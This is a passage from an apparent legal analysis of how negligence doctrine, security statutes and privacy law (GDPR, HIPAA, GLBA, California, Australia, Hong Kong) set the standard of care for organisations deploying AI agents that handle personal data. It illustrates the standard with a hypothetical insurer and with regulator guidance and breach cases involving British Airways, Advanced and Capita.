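The £60,000 version is worth its cost once the chance of a leak without approval exceeds about 1.3%, and the £150,000 version once it exceeds about 3.3%. Two honest experts could easily disagree about a new agent by more than the gap between those figures. The Sedona Conference points to established methods for estimating security risks in response to cynics who expect courts to pick whatever probability gives the result they want. Those methods work best with a history of similar incidents, and an agent deployed in the spring has little history.

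The formula is still useful when P is this uncertain, because some precautions are worth their cost at every plausible value of P. If the insurer could prevent the same share of leaks for £5,000 a year, perhaps by keeping diagnoses out of the agent's memory, it should do so even on the lowest estimate. The insurer can also reduce the uncertainty by testing the agent on invented letters before launch. Under the Sedona test, an organisation is responsible for risks it could have discovered, but not for those that nobody could reasonably have known about at the time. An insurer that skipped a cheap test would therefore have trouble using its ignorance of P as a defence.

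The Sedona Conference counts slower service and any new risks that a precaution creates as part of its burden, along with wages. If employees have to approve replies, customers wait longer and more people see their medical details. The benefits include harm averted for everyone affected, not only for the person suing. Whether the organisation could afford the precaution is not directly part of the test, so a small firm doing something risky and of little value might have to stop. A well-designed precaution does not help an organisation that implements it badly. If the benefits of proper human approval would have outweighed its burden, an insurer that adopts it but never tells one of its offices is in much the same position as an insurer without it.

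### Harms that are hard to price

One objection to this method is that it undervalues privacy, because the distress of having a neighbour learn about a psychiatric diagnosis has no price, unlike wages or software. The Sedona Conference makes this problem more visible by counting only harm that local law remedies, though it acknowledges that courts disagree about emotional distress and invasion of privacy. Suppose £4.5 million of the insurer's £6 million loss is distress that the local courts do not compensate. Approval then averts only £22,500 of counted loss a year, so the insurer may omit the £60,000 version, even though its customers would suffer just as much.

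In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, Wright criticizes the test more broadly, arguing that courts seldom mention it and almost never decide cases by it. They rely instead on ideas of justice that take account of people's rights and relationships with one another. By Wright's count, even Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and did not really apply it in any of them. On this view, it matters that the insurer keeps the savings from automation while its customers, who never agreed to the risk, bear much of the harm.

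Hand himself acknowledged in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) the "inherent uncertainties" of applying a formula to things that have no common measure, but he still thought it could help to identify which factor decides a case. This suggests a partial reply to the objection, because a judge does not have to put an exact price on a leaked diagnosis. In the original example, approval costs £60,000 and lowers the chance of a leak by 1.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a serious leak would do more than £4 million of harm. If such a leak would expose 2,000 people, that is £2,000 each. Someone who could not say what a person's medical privacy is worth might still be confident that it is worth more than £2,000.

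This reply works when a court is willing to count distress but unsure how much weight to give it. It does not help when the law excludes distress altogether, because the rules on compensable harm then make L too low, however carefully the court does the arithmetic. A court that replaced the formula with a vaguer idea of fairness would still have to decide how much protection is enough, but it could more easily consider who benefits from the risk and who bears it.

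### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

Courts often avoid such calculations by looking at what other organisations do. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers (*The T. J. Hooper*, Hand 1932). With radios, their masters would have heard the forecast and should have sheltered behind a breakwater.

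The tugs' owner appealed and lost. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a set of extracts for economics students, reproduces the famous passage from Hand's opinion. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the care common in a trade, but observed that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts have the final word on what care requires. Radio sets were cheap, reasonably reliable and obviously useful.

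Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. The Sedona Conference gives it more weight when it favours the claimant. An organisation that ignored a well-known precaution its industry generally takes has to justify itself, for example by showing that its risks were different, that it had an equally good alternative, or that the precaution's burden would have outweighed its benefit. An organisation that followed common practice can use that in its defence, but it carries less weight because the whole industry may have been careless. *Bolam* gives English professionals more protection, although judges can still reject a professional practice that has no logical basis.

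*The T.J. Hooper* is also helpful for AI agents because tug owners had no settled practice, and agent deployers still have none. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left that to their crews. Hand reasoned that where some operators had thought a device necessary, they were right and the others were "too slack". If a few insurers already stop their AI agents from remembering diagnoses, a claimant could use their example against an insurer that does not.

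That reasoning needs a limit, or the most cautious company would set the standard for everyone, even though the law requires only reasonable care. Radios were cheap and had proven useful, and those two conditions supply the limit. An expensive safeguard that one insurer has adopted with uncertain results is much weaker evidence of what reasonable care requires than a simple setting that several insurers use and that has been shown to work.

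The lack of custom can also hurt claimants. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected a negligence claim against a service provider that had suffered a breach, because the claimant had produced no evidence of the standard of care, such as the security measures ordinarily used in the provider's industry. A customer suing the insurer would probably need an expert to explain what competent deployers were doing at the time. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts also examine an AI system's own safety architecture as a proxy for the care people took.

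In *Negligence & AI*, Och expects American courts to piece together a standard from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and the defendant's own policies. Defendants will argue that no settled standard existed. Claimants will look for ambitious promises in company documents and argue that the company failed to meet its own standard. If the insurer's policy requires an employee to check every sensitive reply, but nobody does, the policy could be more damaging than having none. Och advises companies to write realistic policies and follow them. This seems better than writing nothing down, since an insurer without a policy would have little evidence that it had considered the risk.

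### When breaking a statute counts as carelessness

Legislatures sometimes decide in advance that a precaution is worth its cost. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, a court can treat a statute or regulation as the standard of care, so that breaking it establishes carelessness without the court separately weighing costs and benefits. The claimant must still prove causation and damage. Some states let the defendant rebut the presumption of carelessness or offer an excuse, while others treat the violation only as evidence for the jury. The Sedona Conference prefers a rebuttable presumption for data security because technology changes quickly and a required control may no longer be worth its cost. Regulators' guidance does not trigger the presumption because it lacks the force of law.

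The doctrine is most useful when a law requires something specific, such as encrypting a particular kind of record. It adds much less when the law requires only reasonable security, because the court must still decide what was reasonable. American judges also disagree about whether claimants can rely on a law that only a regulator may enforce. Federal judges in Georgia allowed negligence per se claims based on the Federal Trade Commission Act over data breaches at the credit bureau Equifax and the restaurant chain Arby's. In 2019, a federal appeals court refused to let claimants suing the grocery company SuperValu use the Act to establish a breach of duty, because Congress had left its enforcement to the Commission alone.

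English law has no general doctrine of negligence per se, but a claimant can use a regulatory failure as evidence of carelessness. Suing under the UK GDPR instead would not entirely avoid weighing cost against risk, because its Article 32, on security, also refers to both.

### Defences for following a security framework

Some US states reward organisations that follow a recognised security framework. Ohio's law, which took effect on 2 November 2018 (Ohio Revised Code, *Safe harbor requirements*, 2018), gives them an affirmative defence. A defendant that proves it qualifies can defeat a tort claim that poor security led to a data breach.

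To qualify, a business must have a written cybersecurity programme and comply with it. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lists the acceptable frameworks, including several from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international ISO 27000 series. The programme must suit the business's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. In principle, an insurer that qualified could defeat a claim even if it had not taken a £60,000 precaution that would have reduced expected loss by £90,000.

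But the defence may not cover the insurer's misdirected letter. For this defence, Ohio defines a data breach as unauthorised access to and acquisition of data that creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. A diagnosis sent to an honest stranger is humiliating but probably creates no such risk. The Ohio Revised Code's *Affirmative defense* contains a separate defence for licensed insurers that comply with the state's insurance cybersecurity rules. That defence covers breaches of "nonpublic information", so an Ohio insurer would need to check it too.

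Texas offers much less protection. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, a business that had a qualifying cybersecurity programme at the time of a breach does not have to pay exemplary damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. It still has to compensate people for their losses. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) stresses that this is not immunity from all liability, and the statute leaves existing duties of care unchanged.

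Only businesses with fewer than 250 employees can use the Texas protection, and the requirements increase with size:

- **Fewer than 20 employees:** simplified measures, including password policies and staff training.
- **20 to 99 employees:** moderate measures, including a basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security standards.
- **100 to 249 employees:** full conformity with a recognised framework.

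A ten-person insurance broker could therefore qualify with good passwords and trained staff, even if its agent can read the firm's entire mailbox. This result is easier to defend in Texas, where the broker would still owe ordinary compensation, than under a law that barred the claim entirely.

Both states require businesses to keep up with revisions to the frameworks, generally within a year. A year is sensible for replacing a firewall but may be too long for agents, because a business could keep its legal protection while using a dangerous memory setup for months after the framework it follows was revised to list that setup as dangerous.

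## What privacy statutes require as adequate safeguards

Privacy statutes make security compulsory, whereas the Ohio and Texas laws reward businesses that choose to follow a security framework. Most privacy statutes require only "appropriate" or "reasonable" protection and leave the deployer to work out what that means for its own systems. They differ in what the deployer must consider and in how many precautions they name.

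### The GDPR's risk-based test

Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR makes "appropriate security" a basic principle of data protection. Under Article 32, controllers and processors must decide what is appropriate by considering the state of the art, the cost of a measure, the nature and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe the risks to people are. The article lists encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), resilient systems, the ability to restore lost data, and regular testing, but requires each only where appropriate.

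These factors resemble those in the Hand formula but cover more kinds of harm. Article 32 refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include loss of confidentiality and damage to reputation, so a regulator can count distress that a negligence court might leave out. The article lists cost as only one of several factors, so the insurer could not safely omit a precaution just because it cost slightly more than the harm it would avert. However, the EU's highest court has held that a leak does not by itself prove that the measures were inadequate.

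Article 24 also requires a controller to be able to demonstrate its compliance and to update its measures when necessary. An insurer that took sensible precautions but kept no record of them could therefore be in breach even if nothing had gone wrong.

Article 25 concerns timing and default settings. A controller has to build data protection into a system when it chooses how to process the data, not only once the system is running. For the insurer, that means when it decides to use an agent and whether to give it long-term memory. By default, the system may process only the data that each purpose requires. This limit applies to how much data the system collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. The rule on defaults, unlike the rest of Article 25, does not mention cost, so the expense of finer permissions would be a weak excuse for giving the agent access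 to all 200,000 policy files.

Parts of the GDPR are written for human staff. Article 32 requires steps to ensure that any "natural person" with access to personal data handles it only on the controller's instructions, and an AI agent is not a natural person. This probably makes little difference, because the controller must secure the processing whether a person or an AI agent carries it out.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. The package was still a proposal in April 2026, when *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed it alongside other EU legislation. Among other things, it would change when companies have to report a breach, but it would not change the security test in Article 32. Companies that supply agents also have duties under several other EU laws, including the AI Act, which has its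 own rules on logging. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a supplier should start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is good advice for deployers too, since they can't assess the risk under Article 32 without knowing what the agent can reach.

### Federal rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. The FTC enforces data security mainly through its power over unfair business practices, under a test that does not specify any security controls. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

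If a hotel chain's agent answers guests' emails and sends one guest's card details to another, the guest could hardly have avoided the injury, because guests cannot see which files the agent can open. Card fraud is also a substantial injury. It is harder to show that leaking a diagnosis is unfair, because the FTC's policy since 1980 has been that emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

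Health data have a separate regime under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), whose Security Rule covers electronic health data held by healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors. The rule would apply to physiotherapy notes in a health insurer's electronic files, but usually not to the same notes in a car insurer's.

Organisations under the Security Rule must protect health data against "reasonably anticipated" threats and impermissible disclosures. When choosing safeguards, they may consider their size and capabilities, their technical infrastructure, the cost of a measure, and how likely and serious the risk is. Some measures are mandatory, including a risk analysis and a unique identifier for each user. A hospital that ran an agent under a nurse's login would struggle to tell from its records whether the nurse or the agent had opened a file.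 Other measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means an organisation can leave them out if it documents why they would be unreasonable in its case and adopts an equivalent where that is reasonable.

In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing most of this flexibility. The proposal would make encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory with few exceptions, and would require vulnerability scans every six months and a test attack every year. The department estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion, and hospital groups objected strongly. The existing distinction applies until a final rule replaces it.

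The FTC's Safeguards Rule under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act is more specific. It applies to financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers, while state insurance regulators oversee insurers. Each business needs a written security programme that suits its size, activities and the sensitivity of its customer information. Most programmes must include a named person in charge, a written risk assessment, encryption, multi-factor authentication, activity logs, oversight of suppliers and disposal of old data. Businesses must also limit authorised users to the customer information they need for their duties. Those that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of these requirements.

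*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a consumer credit business that used agents to check the identity of new customers. The company's access system was designed for employees with job descriptions, and it had no procedure for limiting an agent's access to what one task required. Staff therefore gave the agents service accounts with far broader permissions than they needed. Reviewers then found access grants that no role could justify, which led to an adverse audit finding even though nobody had attacked the system. The paper covers a single deployment, but the mismatch is probably common, because most companies designed their access controls for people.

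Rules that list more controls may still not keep up with agents. In April 2026 the federal banking regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk and, as Guda and colleagues point out, excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to rely on their general risk management for these systems.

### California's duty and its audits

A California statute requires businesses to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices" appropriate to the nature of the personal information they hold, but does not define them further. In 2016 the state's attorney general took the nonbinding view that a business lacked reasonable security if it had not implemented all the applicable controls on a list from the Center for Internet Security.

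Consumers can sue, without proving financial loss, if a failure of reasonable security leads to the theft or unauthorised disclosure of certain unencrypted data, including medical information. Since January 2025, a court can award between $107 and $799 per consumer per incident, or actual damages if these are higher. The statutory award for one misdirected letter is therefore small, but if an agent exposed the files of 200,000 Californians in one incident, the total would be between $21.4 million and about $160 million.

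Regulations in force since 1 January 2026 also require some businesses to have an annual cybersecurity audit. The requirement covers businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also covers those with revenue above roughly $26.6 million that, in a year, process the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. The largest must complete their first audit by 1 April 2028, those with revenue between $50 million and $100 million by 2029, and the rest by 2030.

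The auditor may be an employee but must be independent of the people who run the security programme. The audit covers areas such as access controls, encryption, logging and supplier oversight, and it must identify gaps and describe how the business plans to close them. An executive certifies to the California Privacy Protection Agency that the audit has taken place. The regulations do not mention agents separately, but an auditor could hardly assess who has access to customer data without looking at the agents that read it. The privacy regulations do not apply to information that falls under the state's Insurance Code, so an insurer would first have to separate that information from the rest.

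The audit rules require a business to examine its precautions every year and put the weaknesses in writing, which should make it harder to argue later that nobody knew about them. The rules do not make "reasonable security" any more precise.

### Australia and Hong Kong

Australian Privacy Principle 11 requires organisations to take "such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances" to protect personal information from misuse, interference and loss, and from unauthorised access, modification or disclosure. They must also destroy or de-identify information they no longer need. Under the regulator's guidelines, organisations should consider how much information they hold, how sensitive it is, what harm could follow, and how much time and money a precaution would take. The guidelines define misuse to include use for a purpose that the Privacy Act does not permit, so the principle covers what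 an organisation's own agent does as well as what intruders do.

A December 2024 amending act clarified that reasonable steps include technical and organisational measures. It left out a broader reform that would have required every use of personal information to be fair and reasonable, which the government had accepted in principle in 2023.

Hong Kong's Data Protection Principle 4 requires "all practicable steps" to protect personal data from unauthorised or accidental access, processing, erasure, loss or use. An organisation must consider the kind of data and the harm a leak could do, where it stores the data, the security of its equipment and transmissions, and the integrity and competence of people with access. The statute defines "practicable" as "reasonably practicable", which brings the standard closer to "reasonable steps" than its wording suggests. The penalties are weak because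 breaking the principle is not in itself an offence, and an organisation can be fined only if it defies an enforcement notice from the Privacy Commissioner. A government paper of January 2020 proposed linking fines to turnover.

| Law | Flexible or prescriptive | Factors weighed | Named controls | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 5(1)(f), 24, 25 and 32 | Flexible | State of the art, cost, nature and purposes of processing, risk to people | Encryption, pseudonymisation, recovery and testing, where appropriate | National data protection authorities | Article 5: €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Articles 25 and 32: €10 million or 2% |
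| FTC unfairness test | Flexible | Substantial injury, avoidability, countervailing benefits | None | FTC | Usually no fine for a first violation; $53,088 for each violation of an order (2025 figure) |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Mixed | Size, capabilities, infrastructure, cost, probability and seriousness of risk | Risk analysis, user identifiers, audit controls; encryption is addressable | Department of Health and Human Services; state attorneys general | Over $2.1 million a year for repeated violations of one provision |
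| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Safeguards Rule | Mostly prescriptive | Size, complexity, activities, sensitivity of information | Encryption, multi-factor authentication, need-based access, logs, disposal | FTC, for businesses within its remit | As for the FTC unfairness test |
| California "reasonable security" duty | Flexible | Nature of the information | None in the statute | Privacy agency, attorney general, consumers | $7,988 per intentional violation (2025 figure), plus damages to consumers |
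| California audit rules | Prescriptive about the audit, flexible about security | Size and complexity of the business, nature of its processing | Audit covers access, encryption, logs, suppliers and more | Privacy agency, attorney general | $7,988 per intentional violation (2025 figure) |
| Australian Privacy Principle 11 | Flexible | Circumstances, including sensitivity, harm and cost | Technical and organisational measures, destruction of old data | Information Commissioner, through the Federal Court | Serious cases: the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit or, if the court cannot value the benefit, 30% of turnover for the period |
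| Hong Kong Data Protection Principle 4 | Flexible | Kind of data, harm, storage, equipment, staff, transmission | None specifically | Privacy Commissioner; criminal courts | First conviction for defying a notice: HK$50,000 and two years in prison, plus a daily fine |

Deployers face the highest penalties in Europe and Australia, where the legal standards give the least detail about which controls they must use.

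### Whether a vague standard is fair

Companies have argued that punishing them under such general wording is unfair. The leading American case is *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. It also alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points.

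Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that unfairness did not extend to data security and that the FTC had never issued rules on what companies had to do. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. It held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, but not to a detailed list of security measures. Much like the Hand formula, the statute calls for weighing costs against benefits, which a company can do for itself. The court also noted that the FTC had published a security guide in 2007 and had brought similar complaints against other companies. After the second break-in at the latest, Wyndham should have realised that a court might find its security inadequate.

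The FTC lost *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), but on a different question. LabMD was a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Its billing manager had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer and accidentally made a 1,718-page file available to other users. The file contained names, Social Security numbers and other details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC had held that LabMD's poor security was unfair and ordered it to adopt a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

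The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down the order. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, and it traced the FTC's theory of unfairness to the law of negligence. But the order did not tell LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, each side would produce an expert on what a reasonable programme contains, and nothing in the order would help a judge choose between them. Since disobeying an order can lead to heavy penalties, the court would not enforce one so vague.

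The two decisions are compatible. *Wyndham* allows a regulator to bring a case under a general standard, and *LabMD* requires the regulator to be precise when it orders a particular company to act. The FTC has since written more detailed orders, partly because of *LabMD*. An order about an AI agent might have to specify which records the agent may open and which messages need approval, although the FTC could bring the case without first publishing such rules.

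This division seems sensible, because detailed rules written in 2023 would have missed much of what agents do now, while a company that faces penalties for disobeying an order needs to know what the order requires. *Wyndham* is less reassuring for a deployer whose agent fails in a new way, since readable card numbers and three break-ins made that case easy. A company whose agent leaked data through an unfamiliar flaw on its first day would have a better argument that it lacked notice, but that argument weakens as regulators publish more warnings.

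### What regulators have said about agents

Regulators in the UK, Spain and Hong Kong published such warnings in 2026. None of their texts is a binding rule.

The ICO published its early thinking about agents in its *Tech futures* report of January 2026, which is expressly not guidance. A chapter of that report, *Data protection and privacy risks*, accepts that deployers do not fully control how an agent behaves, but points out that they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. In its summary, the ICO says that a system's design affects how the law applies to it, and gives examples of poor design, such as agents with no clear purpose or with connections to databases they do not need.

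By October the ICO's tone was firmer. In a statement on 8 October, Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The ICO had also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and deployments of agents. The statement has no legal force of its own, but the ICO can investigate and issue fines.

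On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page document describes how the ICO currently reads the law on six themes, from security to lawful processing, but is not binding. Its practical value lies in its requests for evidence, of which *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30. Eight concern transparency and only three concern fairness and purpose limitation. One of those three asks for real examples of how organisations decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, which suggests that the ICO has seen few such examples.

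The answers will inform the ICO's guidance and its statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO (2026) had already told the government in May that it planned dedicated guidance on agents for 2026/27. The code will carry more weight than guidance because courts and the ICO must take it into account where it is relevant, although departing from it does not automatically break the law.

A month later, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, found that agents do not create a new set of data protection requirements in that industry, but may change how organisations have to understand and apply the existing ones. Its advice to get evidence about how a supplier's system works, and not to rely on contractual assurances alone, would be just as useful to the insurer.

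The AEPD's guide of February 2026 is the most detailed of these texts. The AEPD presents it as an introduction for controllers and processors, not a verdict on any particular use of agents, and warns against rejecting agents irrationally or accepting them uncritically. The guide also covers the Rule of 2, a guideline on which powers an unsupervised agent should not combine. The AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain, so a Spanish deployer would be unwise to ignore the guide, although it does not bind courts or other countries' regulators.

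Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), published guidance on AI agents on 25 August 2026. The PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026) announces the guidance and summarises its nine recommendations. They supplement the PCPD's general framework for AI and draw on Chinese security guidelines for agents from July 2026. The recommendations are advice on how to comply with the privacy ordinance and do not add to it. A deployer that ignored them without a good alternative would probably struggle to show that it had taken all practicable steps.

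The three authorities agree on the main points: they apply existing law to agents and expect the organisation to limit what an agent can access according to its purpose. The ICO and the AEPD both warn against leaving all the responsibility to users. The ICO doubts that members of the public could maintain the necessary controls, and the AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to users or human supervisors as a separate threat. The authorities differ mainly in how confident they are. The ICO is still asking how organisations manage in practice, while the AEPD and the PCPD already recommend measures.

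### Breaking the law with no intruder

When the PCPD announced its guidance on agents, it also reported on three domestic workers who had given lenders their employers' names, addresses and telephone numbers when applying for loans, without the employers' knowledge. After the workers stopped repaying, lenders contacted the employers, and one lender threatened to send a debt collector to an employer's home. The workers knew these details through their jobs, but Hong Kong's Data Protection Principle 3 prohibits using personal data for a new, unrelated purpose without the person's express and voluntary consent. The PCPD sent the workers warning letters.

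An agent can break privacy law even if the data are well secured and never leave the company. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a controller must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Suppose a customer mentions a new baby in a letter about a claim, and the insurer's agent adds this to a sales list for life insurance. The customer wrote to get a bill paid and would hardly expect a sales call. The PCPD calls this gradual expansion in how data are used "function creep" and lists it among the main risks of agents.

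Data minimisation is a separate duty to keep personal data adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. If a customer asks when the next premium is due and the agent loads the whole policy file, including a psychiatric report, the insurer has probably breached this duty, even if the reply is correct and goes to the right person. The purpose was legitimate, but the agent used far more data than it needed.

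Both duties depend on how the insurer defines its purpose. The ICO warns that organisations may choose very broad purposes to cover everything an agent might do. A purpose such as "assisting customers" would rule out almost no data. The narrower purpose of "answering questions about open claims" gives the agent no reason to read another customer's closed file.

Developers and deployers disagree about how strictly to apply data minimisation to agents. Some of those the ICO consulted wanted organisations to choose in advance which information an agent could use for each purpose, perhaps adding more once the agent had proved reliable. Others favoured broader access from the start, because an agent with more context performs better and gives more personal answers. The ICO accepts that agents need data to work, but says organisations should not grant access just because information might be useful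 in future.

The ICO's position is the better reading of the law, since "necessary" has to mean more than "helpful". Under that reading, the insurer could test whether the agent needs medical reports by running it on the same invented letters with and without access to them. If the answers about premiums were equally good without the reports, the agent would not need them for that work. If the answers about physiotherapy claims got worse, the insurer would have a reason to allow access for those claims alone.

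An agent may also infer sensitive facts that nobody gave it. From a few pharmacy receipts, for example, it might conclude that a customer is pregnant and change its reply. The ICO says organisations should assess whether their agents could do this. If they could, the organisation needs a valid legal justification, including one of the special conditions for sensitive data, and must tell people about the possibility. It could instead restrict the agent's ability to make such inferences. The insurer already has to justify using health data to settle claims, but that justification would not necessarily cover a guess about an unrelated pregnancy.

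Duties to limit the use of personal data are less uniform outside Europe and Hong Kong. California requires a business's use of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose, and Australia restricts use for secondary purposes. HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule is in the Privacy Rule, not the Security Rule, and does not apply when providers share data for treatment. The FTC's unfairness test does not impose a general duty to minimise data, but a company that breaks its own privacy promises may be engaging in deception.

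The maximum GDPR fine for violating these principles is 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with 2% for failures under Article 32 alone. But these violations are harder to detect. An agent that reads more personal data than it needs, without sending any to the wrong person, will not usually cause a personal data breach. The insurer may therefore have nothing to report, and the customer whose psychiatric report the agent loaded may never find out.

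## What regulators and courts have found careless in past breaches

Most published decisions on data security concern companies that had already been hacked, because regulators usually learn about poor data protection only after something has gone wrong. Five such cases from 2020 to 2025 involved an airline, a health software supplier, an outsourcing company, a pathology laboratory and a school software company. None concerned an AI agent, but they help show what "appropriate" or "reasonable" security means, because in each one a regulator or court had to say what the company should have done differently.

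### Weak logins at British Airways and Advanced

The attack on British Airways lasted from 22 June to 5 September 2018. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), the attacker used a compromised login for Citrix, a remote-working program, to get into an internal application, then moved across the wider network and altered code. The altered code sent customers' payment details to a fraudulent website. The National Law Review's *ICO issues record £20 million fine to British Airways* reports that the attack affected about 429,612 customers and staff, and that the airline failed to detect it for more than two months.

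The attacker used the login of a cargo supplier's employee, which British Airways had not protected with multi-factor authentication (a second check besides the password, such as a code from a phone). The attacker also found card details in old log files. A testing feature left on since 2015 had been recording them in readable text, although the airline had no business use for them.

Edwin Coe's *British Airways fined £20 million for data breaches* lists three precautions that the ICO thought could have prevented or limited the attack: giving users access only to what they needed, simulating attacks on the airline's systems, and using multi-factor authentication for staff and suppliers. The ICO did not think these would have cost much more, and the airline's systems already offered some of them.

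British Airways did not admit liability and argued, among other things, that thefts of card data had become commonplace. It had more success in challenging the size of the fine. The ICO had proposed £183.39 million under a draft method based on turnover, but dropped that method after the airline objected. According to Bird & Bird's *Information Commissioner fines British Airways plc £20 million*, the ICO then started from £30 million and took off 20% for mitigating factors such as improved security and an offer to reimburse customers, then another £4 million because of the pandemic.

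A login without a second check also let an attacker into Advanced Computer Software, which supplies software to the National Health Service (NHS) and care providers. On the evening of 2 August 2022, the attacker signed in to one of its products with a valid username and password. Nobody has established how the attacker got them. Less than six hours later, the attacker took over an administrator account, probably by exploiting a Windows flaw called Zerologon.

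The attacker copied the data of 79,404 people, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to Advanced. The data included especially sensitive information, such as medical records, for 41,196 of them, and details of how to get into their homes for 890. The attacker then deployed ransomware, which locks up a victim's systems. Advanced had to take products offline for 658 customers, and some waited more than nine months to get them back.

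Microsoft had released a fix for Zerologon in August 2020, and the flaw had the highest possible severity score. Advanced had done some patching but could not show that it had patched the affected server, because it had kept no accurate record and rebuilding the server after the attack had overwritten the evidence. The ICO counted the missing evidence against the company. It also found that Advanced scanned its corporate network for weaknesses but did not regularly scan the health and care systems.

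Advanced had tested a working form of multi-factor authentication in spring 2021. Two products, holding about 95% of the personal data in its health and care systems, already had some form of it. The attacker got in through a product that held some of the remaining 5% and could then reach the rest of the data.

Advanced said its customers had seemed unwilling to adopt the extra login step, partly because some users were part-time cleaners or contract staff without suitable work devices. It could not produce evidence of this reluctance from before the attack. The ICO said reluctance would not have justified leaving out such a basic measure or failing to advise customers to use it. The point about advice is stronger, because Advanced could have recommended the step without the customer approval it said it needed to impose it.

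The ICO cut its proposed fine for Advanced from £6.09 million to about £3.08 million. It started from the legal maximum of £8.7 million and applied 65% for seriousness and 80% for the company's turnover, which gave £4.52 million. It then deducted 15% for Advanced's response to the attack and a further 20% because the company settled and agreed not to appeal. The ICO had originally proposed 70% for seriousness but lowered it, partly because it had no evidence of actual harm to individuals and because nearly half of them had lost no specially protected data. Advanced was acting only as a processor, and Slaughter and May's *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider* notes that it was the first processor the ICO had fined.

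### Unanswered warnings at Capita

Capita runs pension schemes and other services for companies and public bodies. On 22 March 2023 an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Capita's security software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the computer. The attacker took over an administrator account in about four and a half hours, and so could stay in the network after Capita isolated the computer. On 29 and 30 March the attacker copied almost a terabyte of data, including records on 6,656,037 people, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to Capita.

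The administrator account, "backupadmin", was a service account, meant for software rather than a person, but it had some of the most powerful access rights on the network. Capita had no system for confining such accounts to the machines they were meant to manage, or for granting high-level rights only when someone needed them. Its own security testers had reported the problem in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023. Capita fixed one of these findings on 22 March 2023, the day the attacker got in, and another was still open. The systems that lost data had apparently never had a penetration test (a simulated attack).

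Capita aimed to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour. From November 2022, it did so for less than 30% of them each month. Often only one analyst was on shift. Senior managers knew about the poor performance. Staff had asked for more money in September 2022, but the company did not approve the request until January 2023.

Capita accepted that its security had been inadequate but disputed much of the detail. The ICO answered its main arguments as follows.

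- **The one-hour target was an internal ambition, not a legal duty.** The ICO looked at 16 comparable services and found that their average target was also just over an hour.
- **The security team faced an unusual number of alerts in March.** Its record had been worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts.
- **Capita was too decentralised to analyse all its test reports together.** Its own policy required business units to send the reports to a central security office.
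- **The stolen data was too disorganised to be usable.** The attacker had taken ordinary PDF and Word files, and did not need to sort everything in order to misuse some of it.

Capita's objection about the target has some merit, because companies would set easier internal targets if regulators treated every missed one as a breach of the law. But other services' targets gave the ICO an independent benchmark, and Capita's 58 hours exceeded even the slowest of them, which was four hours.

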